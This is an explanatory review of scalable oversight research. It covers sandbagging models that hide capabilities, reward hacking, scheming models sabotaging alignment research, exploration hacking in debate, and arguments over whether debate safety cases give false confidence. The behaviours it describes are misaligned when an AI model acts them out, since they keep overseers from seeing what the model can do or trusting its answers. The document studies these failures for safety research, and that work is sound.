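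Greenblatt and colleagues explain why abilities might be harder to recover in a model that hides them for its own reasons. A locked model follows one simple rule, while such a model's behaviour might depend on its situation in more complicated ways. Their locked models had also just been trained specifically to do the task well, so the good behaviour may have been unusually easy to bring back. And if a model never showed the ability, reinforcement learning would have no good behaviour to reward.

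One of their experiments supports the idea that how a model comes to hide a capability affects how much data it takes to unlock it. They trained very small models on a toy task, locking some from the start and others afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. That was still a small amount, but the main experiments all added the lock afterwards.

A detector that examines a model's internal activity might succeed on a model specially trained to lie by picking up traces of the special training instead of the lying. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in its internal activity, from which researchers can work out the subject. A model whose misalignment emerged over a long and varied training run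 might not have such traces.

Constructed tests can also be too hard. The clue-giver's reward depended on what a flawless overseer would have said, but a real developer has no such overseer. A misaligned model would therefore have to work out for itself where its supervisor was weak. It might well be better at that than Llama 2 7B, so the CodeNames results could overstate or understate the danger.

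The models that Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained on hurried human approval learned to misbehave during training, as did the mathematics solver that wrote fake comments from its judge. In that respect they are better stand-ins than models designed to misbehave. But they were pursuing the reward that the experimenters had given them, so changing the reward might have changed the behaviour. A model with its own aim could behave well under any reward for as long as that served the aim.

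## Whether eliciting a model's knowledge counts as aligning it

A model with its own aims may withhold a correct answer it is able to give. Most scalable oversight experiments measure whether the model's answers are correct, so researchers disagree about whether success in them is progress on alignment at all.

### The argument that alignment is elicitation

Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write a complicated program should also know whether that program does what the user asked. If so, developers need only get the model to apply a concept it already has, rather than teach it what people want, and rough labels may be enough to identify that concept. Jan Leike, one of the paper's co-authors, describes the problem in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as how to fully elicit what a model can do on fuzzy tasks. His examples include judging which of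 two replies is less offensive, and whether an AI agent harmed somebody during a long series of actions. These are partly questions about values, so a model that answered them reliably could supply the rewards for training another.

The case also depends on where deceit comes from. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a common division of the alignment problem into reward misspecification, where the reward doesn't match what the developers want, and goal misgeneralisation, where the reward was right but the model pursues something else in new situations. Better labels address the first problem. If a judge overlooks a bug, training rewards the model for saying that the program is fine. If the judge always finds the bug, training never rewards that answer, and the model has no reason to learn to give it. Two of the training experiments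 fit this account. Models that Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained on hurried approval became more convincing but not much more correct. In the other experiment, a critic delayed the point at which a mathematics solver's accuracy began to fall.

The argument mainly explains how training could have prevented a model from developing a tendency to withhold correct answers. If rewards for deceit created the tendency, accurate rewards would have stopped it from forming. If it came from goal misgeneralisation, or has already formed, the model can earn full reward by answering correctly wherever the judge can check, and the argument gives no basis for predicting what it will do elsewhere. Burns and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that their base models have no long-term goals. They also point out that alignment is "value-agnostic", since the same techniques could align a model with harmful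 values.

Joe Carlsmith separates the two situations in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He imagines models that could do research as well as the best human experts but don't. If they aren't scheming, the cause may be that the field is young, with few good examples to learn from and few experts to give feedback. More data and better evaluation would then help. Scheming models might sabotage their research or hold back good work. Carlsmith notes that they could hold back good work even if people can tell good research from bad, because people can only evaluate the work a model submits.

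He sees three ways developers could succeed: scheming doesn't arise, they detect or prevent it, or they get good research out of scheming models anyway. He calls the last of these "quite scary". In that case elicitation succeeds but alignment fails, because the developers get the research from a model that would still rather have withheld it and might do something worse at the next opportunity.

### The charge of relabelled capability research

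Ren and colleagues, who called much scalable oversight research repackaged capability work, blame the habit of treating accuracy as if it were honesty or safety. As one symptom, they say people increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for feedback on a model's reasoning steps and for raising its mathematics scores. In ordinary computing, they say, it is easier to tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If speed and security were as entangled as capability and safety are in AI, someone could present a faster chip as security research. They want safety research to improve safety more than it improves everything else.

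Ren and colleagues list arguments for and against working on scalable oversight and call both sets "dubious", because they think verbal arguments can't settle the matter. The case for it is that there is no other clear way to make sure a superhuman model isn't writing subtly malicious code. The case against it is that developers will need superhuman feedback just to keep improving their models, once labels from ordinary workers are no longer good enough, so the research removes an obstacle to more capable AI, while monitors and lie detectors could handle much of the danger.

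The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* raises a similar doubt. Supporters of scalable oversight often give the example of an AI chief executive whose decisions no person could evaluate. The post argues that nobody should be trying to build one, and that the aim should be to align AI systems robustly.

Burns and colleagues concede that some of their techniques may be general advances in machine learning. But a technique can improve both capability and safety, and Ren and colleagues' own results suggest a better way to distinguish the two. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations in everyday situations, but no better, and if anything worse, on MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games. Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish tests of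 knowledge from tests of propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring.

A model that is unwilling to share what it knows may still answer a science test honestly and score high, or it may hold back and look less capable than it is. Neither score reveals the unwillingness, so Ren and colleagues are right that accuracy on these tests can't certify safety. The methods themselves may still contribute to safety. A debate would raise judge accuracy if it stopped such a model from lying successfully, but also if it only passed on facts the judge lacked, and overall accuracy doesn't show which happened.

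### Coherent answers and the wrong values

In 2025, a critic on an internet forum raised a related doubt about whether the tests of unsupervised elicitation measured safety. In this method, developed by Wen and colleagues, a strong model looks for labels that are easy to predict from one another. The truthfulness test covers popular misconceptions, so a model can do well on it by being knowledgeable. The chat data, which supposedly covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, consists mostly of innocent requests. One example has little to do with avoiding harm. A user asks for a sudoku puzzle, and the choice is between a reply that claims to have attached one and a reply that starts to explain what a sudoku is.

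The critic's deeper objection was that oversight should robustly pass on the right values to a more powerful model, and many different sets of values are internally consistent. Suppose a model could rate ten business plans either all by profit or all by fairness to customers. If each rating has a probability of 0.9 given the others, the logarithms add up to −1.05 for either set of ratings. If neither set contains contradictions, the search scores them equally and does not favor fairness. The critic added that if a method for helping AI train better AI counts as safety research, recursive self-improvement might count too.

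One reply in the discussion set out what would have to be true for the method to help:

- People can label easy tasks well, but training on those labels isn't enough to produce helpful, honest and harmless behaviour on hard tasks.
- Reliable labels for hard tasks cost too much. Unreliable ones are affordable and bring out most of the model's ability, but they also teach it to exploit their errors.
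- Unsupervised elicitation brings out the same ability, and what the model learns is the most natural extension of its behaviour on easy tasks.
- The most natural extension is to go on being helpful, honest and harmless.

The person who wrote this called the assumptions about naturalness sketchy, but found the argument fairly plausible overall and thought the work clearly qualified as safety research. This is a fair defence of doing the research, but defending the method this way means accepting the critic's main point, because coherence selects the right values only if they are also the most natural ones for the model. Experimental support is mixed. The natural pattern was usually the correct one on standard tests, but often not on the misleading data that Canavan and colleagues used.

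Others defended the wider research programme. One argued that safety and capability research often overlap, and that AI companies and their investors already spend about 30 times as much on capabilities, so an occasional project with both uses does little harm. Another participant, who knew some of the researchers, was confident that they cared about safety. Someone else replied that a company's incentives can skew its research without anyone intending it. Neither point about motives is relevant to whether coherent answers reflect the right values.

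By the critic's argument, the search might keep an unwilling model's false denials. Suppose the model denies that a bug exists whenever the bug would give it more access to a computer system. Those denials follow a rule, so they could predict one another as well as honest reports would. The usual protection is to run the search on a base model, which may not have any such aim. Burns and colleagues make the same assumption.

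### Judge accuracy as one premise in a safety case

An intermediate view is that accurate supervision is necessary for alignment but not sufficient. Buhl and colleagues give the most detailed account of what else is needed. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

In their example, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours, and it returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking data. To prevent this, the company has trained the agent through debate and goes on doing so while the agent is in use. The argument for safety has four parts:

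1. Debate training has reached an approximate equilibrium.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a fixed limit.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Judge accuracy bears on the second claim. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal process that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and asks a judge about each. Debate reaches the same result with less work, so it inherits any systematic errors in those judgments. Random errors should cancel out during training, but a bias that a debater could exploit would not. Researchers can look for bias by running trial debates in subjects such as mathematics and comparing the verdicts with known answers. Nearly all the judge accuracy figures from debate experiments are evidence of this type.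 Buhl and colleagues warn that good judgment on such questions may not carry over to questions that nobody can verify, and they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about how much AI assistance can extend a judge's abilities, and finds it hard to imagine untrained online workers evaluating new research in string theory.

The other premises need other kinds of evidence:

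| Premise | What could go wrong | Evidence that Buhl and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Judges make no large systematic errors | Training rewards answers that appeal to a bias | Trial debates with known answers |
| Obfuscated arguments don't win | A liar wins with a flaw that neither debater can locate | A proof about the debate protocol |
| Training converges on the honest equilibrium | Training settles on some other behaviour | Levelling rewards, and theory that doesn't exist yet |
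| The model explores | It avoids good strategies so that training can't reinforce them | Exploration guarantees, which nobody yet knows how to provide |
| The stakes of each decision are low | A handful of errors is enough for a disaster | Analysis of the possible threats |

The premise about exploration covers a model that deliberately withholds what it knows. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument to its opponent's claim, to keep people from learning of it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. Even a judge who gave the right verdict on every debate would never see the missing argument. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, the speaker likewise lists convergence as a separate requirement, and says this essentially means blocking exploration hacking.

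Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to check whether a model is passing up reward. For example, developers could freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it had been playing as well as it could. Developers could also sample many answers from a model they trust to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring. An advantage of these checks is that nobody has to define scheming or read the model's motives. But they are useful only if the reward is accurate, so exploration and judge accuracy depend on each other.

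Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts as dishonest and a true answer given for bad reasons counts as honest. This seems to conflate honesty with accuracy, as Ren and colleagues complain, but the sketch compensates by assuming that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a session and its error rate is 0.1%, so about ten actions are bad. The company is probably safe if effective sabotage takes 50 bad actions, but it is not safe if sabotage takes five, however good the judge is. The agent must also be unable to coordinate across sessions, or small errors could build up.

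They also give a rough limit on the total harm, up to a constant:

total harm ≤ ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ρ is the most harm that one decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, T is the number of decisions and ε′ is the error rate at equilibrium. If T rises from 10,000 to 40,000, the first term doubles and the second quadruples. A better judge can help lower ε′, but it does not change ρ, which depends on what the agent has access to. The argument therefore fails where a single decision could be catastrophic.

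The researchers say that current techniques don't support a strong argument of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly. Engineers in industries with long experience of safety cases use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly presented them as justifications for a finished system. This objection applies less to the debate sketch than to most safety cases, because the sketch depends on how developers train the agent and what they do after deployment.

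### Competing definitions of scalable oversight

Some of the disagreement comes from how people use the term "weak-to-strong generalisation". Burns and colleagues introduced it as an analogy for people supervising superhuman models, which makes it a model of the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve. Yet researchers often discuss it as a separate method that could be combined with scalable oversight. When someone on another forum asked whether it is an alignment technique at all, one reply called it both a research area within scalable oversight and a phenomenon in which a student learns what a weaker teacher was trying to demonstrate. On this view, it becomes a technique only when somebody specifies how people will provide the demonstrations and how the student will use them.

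The answer depends on what scalable oversight is supposed to achieve:

| Definition of scalable oversight | Place of weak-to-strong training | What a high performance gap recovered (PGR) would show |
|---|---|---|
| Improving people's ability to supervise (Burns and colleagues) | Outside it, because the supervisor stays as weak as before | Nothing about oversight, but progress on a neighbouring problem |
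| Giving accurate feedback in training despite judges' limited skill and time (Buhl and colleagues) | Inside it, if the student's answers become feedback for another model | Better feedback, if the result holds on tasks without known answers |
| Robustly passing on values to a more powerful model (the 2025 critic) | Inside it only if the student takes on the values | Very little, since the student may only have learned the task |

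*Oliver Daniels Koch's Shortform* counts eliciting latent knowledge as an approach to scalable oversight. Burns and colleagues see their experiments as a way to study that problem and honesty. But the problem as originally posed requires methods that work under worst-case assumptions, and the student models in their experiments had no incentive to hide anything.

These definitions also differ on what counts as failure. Suppose an unwilling model lies in a debate, its opponent exposes the lie and the judge reaches the right answer. The procedure has worked as a way to get accurate feedback, but not yet as a way to pass on values, because the model still lied. Repeated penalties might eventually change its behaviour.

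### Whether partial success breeds false confidence

Even a method that improves safety could do harm if people trusted it too much. A reader raised this worry in a 2024 comment on an online summary of the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues. The reader expected debate research to first produce a method that appeared to work but failed catastrophically, and only later one that did work. The reader therefore thought that any reduction in risk from debate had to be weighed against the extra risks developers would take because they felt safer.

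A defender of the research replied that the same argument would suggest that most safety work in other fields was harmful, yet that work reduced risk overall. The defender guessed that the people who put seat belts in cars had not spent much time on whether drivers would become more reckless. The defender also did not think that stopping all work on building safe AI would do much to slow the race for more capable systems.

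The reader answered that AI is too different from cars for the comparison to be very informative. The reader also worried that if safety teams at several AI companies pursue similar methods, governments may conclude that experts consider those methods adequate, when the teams may simply see no realistic alternative. If that was the teams' reason, the reader wanted them to say so loudly. The reader preferred research that starts from worst-case assumptions, because it is more likely to uncover fundamental problems.

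The defender saw this as a different objection, about whether weak safety measures use up the willingness to adopt stronger ones. That depends on how much people will give up for safety, how much time remains and whether stronger measures are feasible. The defender was fairly hopeful about the first two and pessimistic about the third. The reader added a fourth factor, how much safety the weak and strong measures would each provide, and suspected that this was their real disagreement.

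The comparison with seat belts is weakest for a model that knows the answer but prefers not to give it. Engineers can crash a car to see whether the belt holds, but most oversight experiments don't include an unwilling model, so a developer could see excellent scores until one caused harm. This supports the reader's concern about confidence more than it supports abandoning the research, since the exploration tests that might expose such a model would come from the same field. Debate could also still reduce the harm from models that make sincere mistakes or have learned to please a careless judge. How much protection this provides depends on how likely developers are to end up with an unwilling model, which a judge's accuracy doesn't measure.
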